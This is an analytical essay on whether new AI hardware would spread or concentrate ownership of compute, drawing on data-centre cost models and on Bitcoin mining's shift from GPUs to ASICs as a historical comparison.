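A data centre cannot operate until it has power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, starting a year late cost about $550 million over the site's life, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. Paying 8% more for servers and networking, roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range for the discount, would cost a site of that size about $210 million. Getting power a year earlier is therefore worth more than twice as much as the discount.

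The result comes from a model built mostly on public data, and its authors call their conclusions tentative. The waits are better documented. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator needs about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and GE Vernova says it has sold all its gas turbines through 2028.

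Large operators probably cope better with these waits, though this is an inference. Unlike a company with a single site, one with twenty under way can send its chips to whichever gets power first. Large operators can also reserve turbines years ahead. Generating power on site can save a year or more. xAI's Colossus facility, for example, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines.

A more efficient chip wouldn't change who holds the power contracts. If it did the same work with a tenth of the electricity, an operator with 1,000 megawatts and one with 10 megawatts could both do ten times as much computing, and the first would still have a hundred times the computing capacity of the second. However, the smaller operator might now exceed a reporting threshold written in operations per second, and so might hundreds of others.

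#### Cooling and construction

Engineers measure a data centre's power overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. At those values, a hyperscaler with a 100-megawatt connection can run 83 megawatts of computers and another operator 71, so the hyperscaler gets 17% more computing. The defaults are based on real data. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, and a survey of sites above 30 megawatts found an average of 1.44. A chip that gave off much less heat would narrow this gap, but ordinary new chips have tended to need more cooling.

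Heim and colleagues name economies of scale as one reason AI developers rent computers instead of building data centres. Engineers who design chemical plants often estimate such economies with the "six-tenths rule". If a plant with capacity Q costs C to build, then

C = k × Q^0.6

where k is a constant. The cost per unit of capacity is k × Q^−0.4, so doubling the plant multiplies the unit cost by 2^−0.4, which is about 0.76. That is a saving of 24%. The rule works for things like tanks, because the amount a tank holds grows faster than the amount of steel in its walls.

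Making a data centre campus larger does little to lower its cost per megawatt. The campus in Abilene consists of buildings that need about 147 megawatts each, and a larger campus has more of these buildings, filled with the same racks, so eight buildings cost nearly eight times as much as one. The developer saves mainly on things the buildings share, such as design work, fibre cables and the substation.

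Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* offers a rough check on the six-tenths rule. It models a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, while the model it builds on gave $10.8 million for a 100-megawatt site. Under that rule, a tenfold increase in size would have cut $10.8 million to $4.3 million. The modelled cost fell by only 21%, or about 7% for each doubling in size, and even this may overstate the effect of size because Epoch AI also switched to newer servers and updated several prices. Both figures come from models, and nobody has yet measured the saving by comparing real sites.

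Cheap land and labour don't help much either. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that a 100-megawatt site would have a similar total cost in the United States and the UAE, although the model leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

#### Cost of capital

Operators pay for their chips years before earning the money back, so the return that lenders and investors demand adds a good deal to the cost. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* argues that hyperscalers can raise money most cheaply because they have many other businesses. BCG reports that the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion data centre has an A+ credit rating and a yield of 6.58%. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, written when the H100 was the leading chip, assumes that a fairly weak operator borrows at 13%. The two rates come from different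 years and the second is hypothetical, so the difference between them doesn't measure the actual gap in financing costs between strong and weak operators.

Some neoclouds have found ways around the problem. SemiAnalysis reports that demand for GPUs was so strong in mid-2026 that a neocloud could get a customer to prepay the whole cost of a cluster. Nvidia's revenue guarantees also reassure lenders. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) reports that CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 by using its H100s as collateral.

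These financing arrangements all depend on a chip that people already trust. A bank that accepts H100s as collateral expects it could sell them if the borrower defaults, but it would have little idea what a used optical processor was worth. A start-up vendor also couldn't offer guarantees on Nvidia's scale. The first buyers of a new kind of chip would therefore need to pay from their own funds or borrow on a credit rating that doesn't depend on the hardware. This would favour the hyperscalers, at least in the early years.

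#### Operating skill

Running thousands of chips together is difficult because one failure can stop the whole job. Vipra and Myers West point out that engineers learn much of the necessary knowledge on the job and can't easily write it down. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.1 Update* estimates the value of this skill by adding the cost of breakdowns, debugging and setup to the hourly rent.

Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* estimates that if every provider charged the same hourly price, Amazon's cloud would cost 9% more than Nebius, a neocloud, once costs beyond that price were included. Lower-rated providers would cost 4–8% more. These results don't suggest that the largest operators are the most skilled, but Nebius commissioned the study, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Still, it's reasonable to conclude that a company can learn to run large clusters well without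 being a hyperscaler. Operators would have to relearn some of this with a new chip.

#### Customers and pooled demand

A cloud company has to own enough chips for its customers' busy periods. If it has many customers and their busy periods fall at different times, it needs less spare capacity for each. Suppose each of n customers needs the same amount on average, and that this need varies with a standard deviation of 30%. If the customers are independent and their demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the spare capacity that covers 99% of cases is

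2.33 × 30% / √n

or about 70% / √n of average demand. A company with one customer that needs 1,000 chips on average has to own about 1,700. A company with 100 such customers needs only 7% spare, or 1,070 chips per customer, which is 37% fewer.

Most of the gain from pooling comes with the first hundred customers. Going from 100 customers to 10,000 cuts the spare capacity needed from 7% to 0.7%, which reduces the number of chips by only 6%. Pooling is therefore a good reason to rent chips instead of owning them, but it gives a hyperscaler little advantage over a neocloud with a hundred customers of similar size.

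The formula also assumes that customers are independent, and AI customers often aren't. Many of them are busy during the same office hours, and a popular new kind of application can make all of them want more chips at once. If the demand of any two customers has a correlation of ρ, the spare capacity becomes

70% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the correlation between customers' demand is 0.5, a company with 100 customers needs 50% spare capacity, compared with 7% if their demand is uncorrelated, and adding more customers can't reduce it below 49%. The 0.5 is an illustration, since cloud companies don't publish the real figure. A hyperscaler may still handle peaks in demand better than a neocloud, because it can postpone some of its own training jobs.

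Pooling also saves less when customers differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue. If one customer accounted for that share of an operator's demand and 55 others accounted for 1% each, the operator would need 32% spare capacity even if each customer's demand were independent of the others'. In practice, a large customer usually signs a long contract and pays for the chips whether it uses them or not, so the customer bears the cost of idle chips. And while demand exceeds supply, as it has recently, operators can rent out nearly all their chips, which leaves almost no spare capacity for pooling to reduce.

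Hyperscalers' large customer base may raise the prices they can charge more than it lowers their costs. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* found in September 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged roughly $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour for capacity without a contract, while specialist providers charged $1.99 to $6.79. The ranges cover different chips, and big customers negotiate their own prices. But if hyperscalers were large because they were cheap, one would expect them to charge less than the specialists. SemiAnalysis attributes the premium to business customers who already keep their data and other software with the hyperscalers. That advantage doesn't depend on the chip, because a new chip wouldn't move the data.

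#### The size of a training run

Some jobs are too large for most operators at any price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that, if past growth continued, the largest training run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. That much hardware might cost around $50 billion, since Microsoft's Fairwater site will cost more than $100 billion and Epoch AI expects it to hold about 5 million H100-equivalents when finished.

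A chip that did ten times as much work per dollar would cut the cost of that run to about $5 billion, which many more companies could raise. But the leading developers would probably move to larger runs, as they have after earlier efficiency gains, so this cause of concentration would remain as long as one operator has to host the whole run.

CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) makes the opposing point that work is moving from large-scale training to inference and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), which smaller cloud companies can serve without a giant data centre. This seems right for much of the market, but the shift would reduce concentration in total compute more than it would increase the number of places where somebody could train a frontier model.

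### How much of the cost advantage a new chip would remove

A cost breakdown from Epoch AI makes it possible to combine these causes. It puts the capital cost of a large AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. A separate Epoch AI model converts capital costs to annual ones by multiplying the cost of servers and networking by 0.24 and the rest by 0.13, based on how long each lasts and what investors expect to earn. That gives $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Electricity, at Epoch AI's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds $0.6 billion. The total is $8.4 billion, close to the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI reports after including staff, taxes and maintenance.

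Suppose a smaller rival builds the same amount of capacity. It pays 8% more for servers and networking and 10% more for construction, and it uses 17% more electricity because of its higher PUE. Its investors also want a return four percentage points higher, which raises the two multipliers to about 0.27 and 0.16. The assumptions about servers and networking and about electricity come from Epoch AI's figures. Those about construction and investor returns are guesses, although SemiAnalysis says that big clouds build more cheaply.

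The next step changes only the line for servers and networking. In one case, a new vendor charges everyone the same price. In the other, it also halves that price.

| | Present chips | Same price for everyone | Same price, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operator's annual cost per gigawatt | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Rival's annual cost per gigawatt | $10.4 billion | $9.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
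| Large operator's advantage | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Rival's extra cost | 24% | 17% | 20% |
| Rival's extra cost if both pay the same for capital | 9% | 3% | 5% |

Ending the discount removes a little over a quarter of the large operator's cost advantage and leaves the rival's costs 17% higher than the large operator's. Halving the price of the chips then slightly widens the percentage gap, because buildings and electricity, where the rival's disadvantage is greatest, make up more of the total cost.

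If both companies could raise money on the same terms, as in the last row of the table, ending the discount would remove about two-thirds of the advantage and leave the rival only 3% more expensive. So the claim that most of the advantage would survive a new chip depends on the gap in financing costs, for which there is little evidence.

The calculation probably exaggerates what a new chip could change, because the $26 billion also pays for networking and ordinary processors. But the discount would matter more if computing equipment made up about 80% of capital spending, as in a Bank of America estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, rather than about two-thirds, which is Epoch AI's figure. Even a gap of a few per cent could be important, since in a market as competitive as Bitcoin mining a small difference in cost can lead to a large difference in market share.

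### What limits an operator's size

Several things slow the largest operators down, despite the many advantages of size. But a limit reduces concentration only if it slows them more than it slows everyone else.

The power grid limits the size of a single site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Grids are growing far more slowly. CUDO Compute, a cloud vendor, reports waits of up to seven years for grid connections in Northern Virginia. It also reports that data-centre companies had asked Dominion, the local utility, for 40.2 gigawatts of connections by February 2025, up from 21.4 gigawatts seven months earlier. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* warns that such numbers overstate real demand because developers file speculative and duplicate requests.

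On-site turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect them to struggle at sites that need several gigawatts. A small operator can sometimes use 20 megawatts of spare capacity that would be too little for a hyperscaler's largest project. However, a hyperscaler that can't get a gigawatt in one place can build ten 100-megawatt sites instead. Because data centres are modular, it would lose little by splitting the capacity, except for the largest training runs. Grid queues therefore limit the size of sites more than the size of operators.

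The largest operators seem to be short of capacity. Google has rented GPUs from SpaceX, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds. Both may have had other reasons, but the deals suggest that even they couldn't build fast enough, which gave other owners room to grow.

Local opposition is harder to measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules as tightening constraints in the United States. They also expect pollution from gas turbines to cause political trouble. One gas plant Google is building for a data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. If residents delay a site by a year, that should cost about as much as any other year-long delay, which is $550 million per 100 megawatts. Opposition may affect hyperscalers most because their projects are the largest and best known, but a small company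 with only one site could lose its whole business to one planning decision.

The hyperscalers are also running short of cash from their operations to pay for new construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same rate, and lenders may start charging them higher interest.

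Sources disagree about how serious an obstacle financing is. SemiAnalysis wrote in mid-2026 that it would be one of the biggest obstacles to making large amounts of compute widely available. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. They could both be right, because SemiAnalysis was describing the whole market and Epoch AI the leading developers. In that case, a shortage of money would stop small operators before hyperscalers, and ownership would become more concentrated even as the hyperscalers slowed down.

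## Bitcoin mining's move from GPUs to specialised chips

In 2013, Bitcoin miners switched nearly all at once from graphics cards, which anyone could buy in a shop, to chips that could only mine. By the end of 2014, the Bitcoin network was computing more than 13,000 times as fast as it had two years earlier. AI operators have not yet all changed chips at once, so mining is one of the better tests of whether new hardware spreads computing among more owners or leaves it with fewer.

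### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public record of transactions, the blockchain, that no bank or company runs. Miners add transactions to the record in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that, when combined with the block's data and run through a standard function called SHA-256, gives a small enough result. There is no known shortcut, so miners' machines guess billions of times a second. The number of guesses per second is called the "hash rate".

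Whoever finds the number wins new bitcoins and some fees from users. The reward was 50 bitcoins a block in 2009 and halves about every four years. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. In July 2017, according to Taylor (2017), miners were sharing 1,800 bitcoins a day. If all of them had doubled their machines, they would still have shared 1,800 bitcoins but paid twice as much for electricity.

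Bitcoin mining involves chip makers, who design the machines; owners, usually called miners, who buy and run them; and pools, which combine the computing power of many owners and split the rewards. Press reports about "mining concentration" usually refer to pools, because pools' shares of total mining are public, but a pool doesn't own the machines that work for it. The owners are the closest equivalent to the operators of AI data centres.

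### From home computers to ASICs

The first miners used the ordinary processors (CPUs) in their own computers. Software for mining on GPUs appeared in September and October 2010. In June 2011 enthusiasts released designs for FPGAs, chips that the buyer can rewire after manufacture. The first ASICs arrived in January 2013. Taylor reports that Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, was the first customer to receive an ASIC machine, and that it earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day.

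The table uses Taylor's examples, with energy calculated from each machine's power and speed. The last row comes from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

| Hardware | Example | Guesses per second | Energy per billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, from 2009 | Fast six-core Intel chip | 33 million | Not given |
| GPU, from late 2010 | AMD Radeon 7970, $450 | 675 million | About 300 joules |
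| FPGA, from June 2011 | Four-chip board, $1,060 | 860 million | 45 joules |
| ASIC, from January 2013 | Avalon machine, $1,299 | 66 billion | 9 joules |
| ASIC, 2017 | Bitmain Antminer S9, $2,100 | 13.5 trillion | 0.1 joules |
| ASIC, June 2024 | Industry average | | 0.03 joules |

CPUs used even more energy per guess than GPUs. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* cites an estimate that a modern ASIC uses about one-millionth as much energy per guess as a 2009 CPU.

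GPU owners had little choice about switching. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Taylor uses, electricity for the GPU in the table costs about $1.42 a day for each billion guesses per second, compared with about 4 cents for the first ASIC. Once a billion guesses per second earned less than $1.42 a day, a GPU owner lost money by leaving the machine on, whatever it had cost to buy. Cambridge Judge Business School's figures imply that the network's hash rate rose about 434-fold during 2013, so a GPU still running at the end of the year would have won roughly 1/434 as many bitcoins as at the start.

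Delivery dates also mattered a great deal. The puzzle's difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks since 2009, and at that rate a buyer whose machine arrived three months late would lose 57% of the bitcoins it could have earned. Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas, took orders for ASICs in June 2012 and aimed to ship in November, but it needed nearly a year to clear the backlog. Taylor reports that large mining operations negotiated to receive the first batches. Early delivery gave them an advantage even though the machines worked just as well in a spare room. Large buyers may also get AI chips first, but this is an inference rather than a documented fact.

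### New chip makers, then very few of them

The first companies to sell mining ASICs were Butterfly Labs, Avalon and ASICMiner, not the GPU makers. Butterfly Labs had been selling FPGA miners, and a founder of Avalon had designed a leading FPGA board. ASICMiner was a start-up whose three Chinese founders wanted to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. It raised about $160,000 by selling shares online.

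That was enough money because a mining chip is simple, with one small circuit repeated many times. ASICMiner could use an old 130-nanometre process while AMD was making GPUs at 28 nanometres. Even Butterfly Labs' more advanced 65-nanometre design needed only about $500,000 for masks, the templates a factory uses to print a chip.

Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017, but only two main contenders, BitFury and Bitmain. By June 2024, according to the Cambridge survey, Bitmain had 82% of the market, MicroBT 15% and Canaan 2.1%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 6,950, nearly four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Mining ASICs attracted many new vendors, but a decade later one of them was nearly as dominant as Nvidia is in data-centre GPUs.

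#### Did the chip makers mine for themselves?

The ownership of machines would have become much more concentrated if the chip makers had kept them, as some did. ASICMiner at first planned to run all its chips in its own data centre on behalf of its shareholders, and started selling hardware only when it had trouble expanding the site. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun (2016), in *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis*, wrote of ASIC makers "becoming exclusive miners". Taylor also found that by 2017 it was common for one company to design chips and run data centres. One reason was that a company can start mining sooner with a machine it doesn't have to package, test and ship.

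The largest makers seem to have behaved differently. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) found little overlap between making machines and mining. It cites Bitmain's 2018 prospectus, in which 95% of revenue came from selling mining hardware, and the official policies of Canaan and Ebang, a smaller maker, not to mine on their own account. The claim that chip makers mostly sold their machines is therefore fair, but only for the biggest vendors and the later years.

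### Who owns the machines

Mining was becoming an industry before ASICs existed. Taylor describes GPU owners who hung five cards over one cheap motherboard and soon needed more power than a house could supply. The most successful moved to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity. In Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun's data, the number of miners peaked just before FPGAs went on sale in 2011, about a year and a half before the first ASIC. The price of a bitcoin peaked that summer at $32 and then collapsed, so better hardware may not be the main reason miners left.

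*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) has the best data on owners. Payments on the blockchain are public, so Makarov and Schoar could follow each pool's rewards to the people it paid, and use an owner's income as a measure of their computing power. They traced most of the 20 largest pools, which by the end of 2020 collected about 90% of all mining rewards.

One study found that the top 10% of Bitcoin miners controlled 90% of mining capacity and that the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. After allowing for pools that could not be traced, the study estimated that 55 to 60 miners controlled half the capacity.

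These figures could understate concentration. About half the rewards went directly to accounts at currency exchanges, where Makarov and Schoar couldn't tell whether two addresses belonged to the same person, so they counted each address as a separate miner. A 2017 Cambridge study, cited in Arnosti and Weinberg's *Bitcoin* (2018), identified eleven large organisations that together controlled more than half of the network.

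The number of miners needed to reach half the capacity was usually below 50 from 2015 to 2017, rose to about 250 at the beginning of 2018, and was back under 50 by the end of 2020. Makarov and Schoar connect this to the price of bitcoin. Small miners enter when the price rises sharply and leave when it falls or the block reward halves, while large miners stay throughout.

The Cambridge survey is the only source for 2024, and it covers 49 mining firms with 48% of the network's hash rate. The world's 49 largest firms must therefore have held at least that share, so ownership was probably about as concentrated as in 2020, or more so.

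Even so, ASIC mining is much less concentrated than AI. Five companies own most AI compute, while the largest 50 or so miners make up half of the Bitcoin network. A regulator who could do ten full audits a year would need five or six years to audit the largest 55 to 60 miners once, and that would leave out the other half of the network, which belongs to tens of thousands of people.

### Pools passed half the network before ASICs

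The DeepBit pool, which opened in February 2011, dominated Bitcoin mining while people were still using GPUs and a few FPGAs, before ASICs arrived in 2013. This suggests that ASICs did not cause the concentration of pools. In *Alert System*, a message to other Bitcoin developers dated 8 September 2011, Luke-Jr (2011) remarked that DeepBit had held over 50% of the network "multiple times now". That was a passing comment, not a measurement, but Bitcoin Wiki's *DeepBit* also records that the pool briefly had more than half.

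Miners join pools because a small miner rarely wins a block alone. The network finds about 52,560 blocks a year, so an owner with 0.001% of the hash rate can expect about half a block a year and has a 59% chance of finding none. In a pool, the same owner gets a small payment every day. Pooling began in November 2010, two months after the first GPU mining software.

Steadier income explains why owners of mining machines join pools, but not why a pool would grow past half of the network's hash rate. A pool with 10% of the hash rate finds about 5,256 blocks a year, and that number typically varies by about 1.4% through luck. At 50%, the variation would be 0.6%, which seems too small an improvement to make owners switch pools. Cambridge Judge Business School attributes the size of the leading pools to lower fees, ease of use and reliable equipment, none of which depends on the chip.

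The leading pools have changed quickly. In December 2012, the blogger organofcorti (2012) noted in *16th december weekly pool and network* that a rival had overtaken DeepBit. In *A mining pool at 46%*, Tucker (2013) forwarded developers a message containing a plan by another pool, BTC Guild, to stay below 51%. In June 2014, SiliconANGLE (2014) described attempts to push the pool GHash back under 51%, and the next month it reported GHash's promise to stay under 40%.

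Owners of mining machines can switch pools almost immediately, which limits what a pool can do to them. But a pool chooses which transactions go into its blocks, so a government could use one to censor payments. In the second half of 2024, four pools together had more than 75% of the hash rate, and the largest, Foundry USA, had 36%. The real concentration may be higher, because some pools that look independent take their blocks from another provider. One company can also be important in two layers. Pools belonging to Bitmain had 28.9% of the hash rate in 2017 (Fortune, 2017), though other people owned many of the machines.

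| Layer | Before ASICs | With ASICs | Part played by the new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | GPU makers such as AMD and Nvidia, then FPGA vendors | Three firms with over 99% in 2024 | Large, since new firms replaced the old ones |
| Owners of machines | Number of miners already falling | About 50 with close to half in 2020 | Some, alongside the prices of electricity and bitcoin |
| Pools | DeepBit above half at times in 2011 | Four pools with over 75% in late 2024 | Probably little |

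### Why small differences in cost can drive miners out

Arnosti and Weinberg offer an explanation for concentration that doesn't depend on the type of chip. In their model, miners compete for a fixed prize. Each miner buys as much computing power as it likes at a constant cost per unit, and wins a share of the prize equal to its share of the total computing power.

Suppose the miners together own Q units and one of them has a share x. If it buys another unit, the unit wins 1/Q of the prize, but a fraction x of that comes from the miner's own machines. The gain is therefore (1 − x)/Q. The miner keeps buying until the gain has fallen to its cost per unit, c, so that

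x = 1 − c × Q

A rival with a higher cost, d, follows the same rule, so it owns machines only if 1 − d × Q is greater than zero. That requires Q to be less than 1/d, so the cheaper miner's share must be more than 1 − c/d. If its costs are 20% lower than those of any rival still active, it holds at least 20% of the total.

In the model, a miner also stays out of the market if the percentages by which cheaper competitors undercut its costs add up to 100 or more. For example, if three competitors have costs 20% lower and five have costs 10% lower, the sum is 110, so the miner doesn't buy any machines.

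The type of chip affects miners' shares only through c and d. A new chip that cut every miner's costs by the same proportion would leave the shares unchanged. It would change them only if some miners got it earlier, paid less for it or had cheaper electricity. Electricity probably matters most. The miners in the Cambridge survey paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs. A home miner paying 20 cents would have electricity costs more than four times as high. If electricity were the only cost, two competitors paying 4.5 cents would be enough to keep that miner out of the market.

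#### What economies of scale add

Arnosti and Weinberg then let larger miners get more from each unit. A miner's share of the prize now depends on its computing power raised to a power a, where a is greater than 1. A miner with share x gains a × x × (1 − x)/q from another unit, where q is the amount it already owns. It buys until this equals c, so its total spending, c × q, is a × x × (1 − x). It makes a loss unless its winnings, x, are at least that much, which requires

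x ≥ 1 − 1/a

If every miner needs at least that share, at most a/(a − 1) miners can survive. With a = 1.25, each needs at least 20%, so at most five can survive, even if they all have the same costs.

An exponent of 1.25 means that doubling a miner's size cuts its cost per unit by about 13%. This is a stronger scale effect than in the previous section's rough estimate for AI data centres, where a site ten times as large cost 21% less per megawatt. The data-centre estimate would put the exponent *a* at about 1.11, which would leave room for nine firms. The six-tenths rule from chemical plants would leave room for two.

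#### Trying the model on AI costs

The cost estimates for AI allow a very rough check of the model. With present chips, the large operator's costs were 19% lower than its smaller rival's. If AI compute were a contest for a fixed prize between five such operators and many smaller rivals, the five would hold about 96% of the compute. If a new chip removed only their discount, their share would fall to about 71%.

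The five hyperscalers actually hold 71% with the discount still in place, so the match with the second figure is a coincidence. Either the true cost gap is smaller than the estimate or the model exaggerates concentration when applied to AI, and probably both. The result is also very sensitive to the cost of capital, since the five would hold about 41% if their rivals could raise money as cheaply as they do.

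### Why large miners can't simply keep growing

Capponi and his coauthors think that mining is less concentrated than public discussion and other academic models suggest. They object to the assumption that the miner with the lowest costs can buy as much computing power as it wants. Miners' contracts with electricity suppliers set a maximum, so each miner has a limited amount of cheap electricity. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a miner with costs 50% lower than everyone else's would take at least half of the prize. If its contract allows it only enough electricity for 20% of the network's computing power, miners with higher costs can supply the remaining 80%.

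Better hardware can help smaller miners catch up. In a model where miners first decide how much new equipment to buy and then compete, those with the highest costs gain most from an upgrade. For example, suppose one miner uses 30 joules for a given number of guesses and another uses 60, and both buy machines that use 20. The first cuts its electricity use per guess by a third and the second by two-thirds.

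Catching up depends on both miners getting the new machines at the same time. The model has separate manufacturers and includes costs for a miner that upgrades quickly, but if the best customers receive the first batches, as Taylor reports, some of the catching up won't happen.

There is good evidence that capacity limits constrain miners' growth. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of firms called the lack of places to install machines a high or very high barrier to growth, and 45% said the same of problems such as late deliveries. In Makarov and Schoar's data, the number of miners needed to reach half the capacity rose to 250 around the beginning of 2018, after a steep rise in price, apparently because the large miners couldn't expand fast enough to take all the extra income.

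By the end of 2020 that number was below 50 again. The two models seem to describe different parts of the cycle. When mining is very profitable, limits on power and sites hold back the large miners and leave room for others. When profits shrink, the small miners leave because their costs are higher. Capponi and colleagues are probably right that better chips don't make concentration worse year after year, since concentration showed no lasting upward trend between 2015 and 2020 even though the hardware kept improving. But they don't show that mining will become widely spread.

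### China's ban in 2021

Makarov and Schoar estimate that 60–80% of mining capacity was in China in the years before April 2020. They inferred this from the exchanges where miners sold their bitcoins. They checked the method against what happened in April 2021, when a coal mine in Xinjiang flooded, the authorities cut the region's electricity for a weekend, and the world's mining capacity fell by more than 35%. Of about 5,000 miners whose daily income they could follow, 460 lost all of it. The miners who lost most of their capacity had mainly been selling their bitcoins on Chinese exchanges, as they had assumed.

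The following month the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks provincial authorities shut down mining sites. By early July the network's hash rate had fallen by about half. Cambridge's map of mining, which relied on location data from a few pools, put China's share at zero that month.

The rest of the world made up the loss within six months. At the end of 2021 the hash rate was 18% higher than a year earlier. The Cambridge map for January 2022 shows about 38% of the network in the United States and about 13% in Kazakhstan. China was back at about 21%, though some of that mining may never have left. Miners can hide their location from a pool, and they had a strong reason to while the police were closing sites.

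There are no good figures for China since then. The Cambridge survey received no data on Chinese mining, and the reports it cites differ on whether a little or a lot continues there. In the survey, 75% of the computing power was in the United States, 7% in Canada and 3% in Paraguay, but American firms were much more likely to respond. Because the survey covered 48% of the network, its US share still implies that at least about 36% of the whole network was in the United States. That is close to a lower estimate that Cambridge Judge Business School quotes from another source.

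China's mining ban shows that a government can quickly close most of the large operators in its territory without controlling the chips. The authorities could put pressure on owners through the electricity supply, whatever machines they used. The ban also shows that closing operators achieves little if they can reopen elsewhere, which is unusually easy for miners. Some Chinese miners had already been moving their machines around the country to follow cheap power, and a mine can run in a simple shed. An AI operator would find it harder to move because a new data centre takes a long time to start up. Its customers could move much faster by renting from a data centre in another country.

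### What carries over to AI

For chip makers, the most important difference between mining and AI is that mining chips need to run only one algorithm, which hasn't changed since 2009. An AI chip has to run many kinds of models, including some that don't exist when its design is finished, and a start-up with $160,000 couldn't develop one. A sudden wave of unknown chip makers is therefore less likely in AI, but the later consolidation that left Bitmain with an 82% share could easily happen among makers of a new AI chip too.

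Mining is harsher for owners because the prize is fixed, so a new machine's income comes entirely from what other machines would have earned. A new AI data centre can serve customers who would otherwise have gone without, so a small operator may grow without taking business from a hyperscaler. This is one reason not to read the formulas above as forecasts for AI.

Mining machines don't need to communicate with one another, so a million of them can mine equally well in one building or in a million homes. Mining should therefore have been the kind of computing most likely to stay with small owners, yet about 50 miners ended up with close to half of it. Training a frontier model requires fast links between chips, which adds a reason for concentration that mining never had. Inference is more like mining, because operators can spread it over many separate machines.

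Bitcoin mining also moved from GPUs, which millions of people already owned, to chips they had to order specially. Frontier AI has few small owners to displace, because its accelerators already cost tens of thousands of dollars each and go mostly to companies. Later upgrades from one ASIC generation to the next may therefore be a better guide to a change of AI hardware than the switch from GPUs to ASICs in 2013. Between 2015 and 2020, ownership followed the price of bitcoin more than the quality of the chips, which supports the view that market conditions matter more than the type of hardware. However, those upgrades improved a familiar design and did not introduce a new substrate.

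Whether the largest GPU miners became the largest ASIC miners or newcomers replaced them matters for AI, but the available evidence doesn't show which happened. Makarov and Schoar's data begins in 2015, and no available record follows individual owners through 2013. The mining sites clearly kept their value. Some miners now use their power connections for AI data centres, long after their first machines became worthless.

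The effect of booms probably does carry over to AI. AI operators are short of chips and power, much as miners were at the start of 2018, and neoclouds have grown quickly in these conditions. If demand for AI compute fell, the smaller and more indebted operators would be the most likely to close, and the hyperscalers could buy their equipment cheaply. A regulator who counted operators during the boom might therefore plan for more than would remain afterwards.

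## Who would own a new kind of AI hardware

Data centres can change their main chip without changing who the largest operators are, and this has already happened once. In the late 2010s Intel supplied more than 90% of server processors. When demand for AI took off, cloud companies moved the fastest-growing part of their spending to Nvidia's GPUs, and Intel lost its dominance of the data centre. Its biggest customers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were the three largest cloud companies before the change and still are.

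The move to GPUs also let in a few newcomers, such as CoreWeave. Whether a more radical change would let in many more depends on what an owner needs besides the chip.

### What theories of innovation predict

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) examines why inventors often earn less from an invention than other companies do. In one of his examples, the British company EMI brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s, but within about eight years it had left the business to competitors such as General Electric. Hospitals needed training, repairs and a sales force that understood them, and General Electric already had all of these. Teece calls them "complementary assets" and argues that when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce ones. An inventor with strong patents can keep more of the profit.

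The complementary assets for a new AI chip are sites with power, staff who can run large clusters, and customers. A start-up with a chip ten times better than a GPU would still need a site with power to run it. It could sell the chips to Microsoft, which would then own them. It could also lease a building and rent out the machines itself, but that would add one operator to the list, not hundreds.

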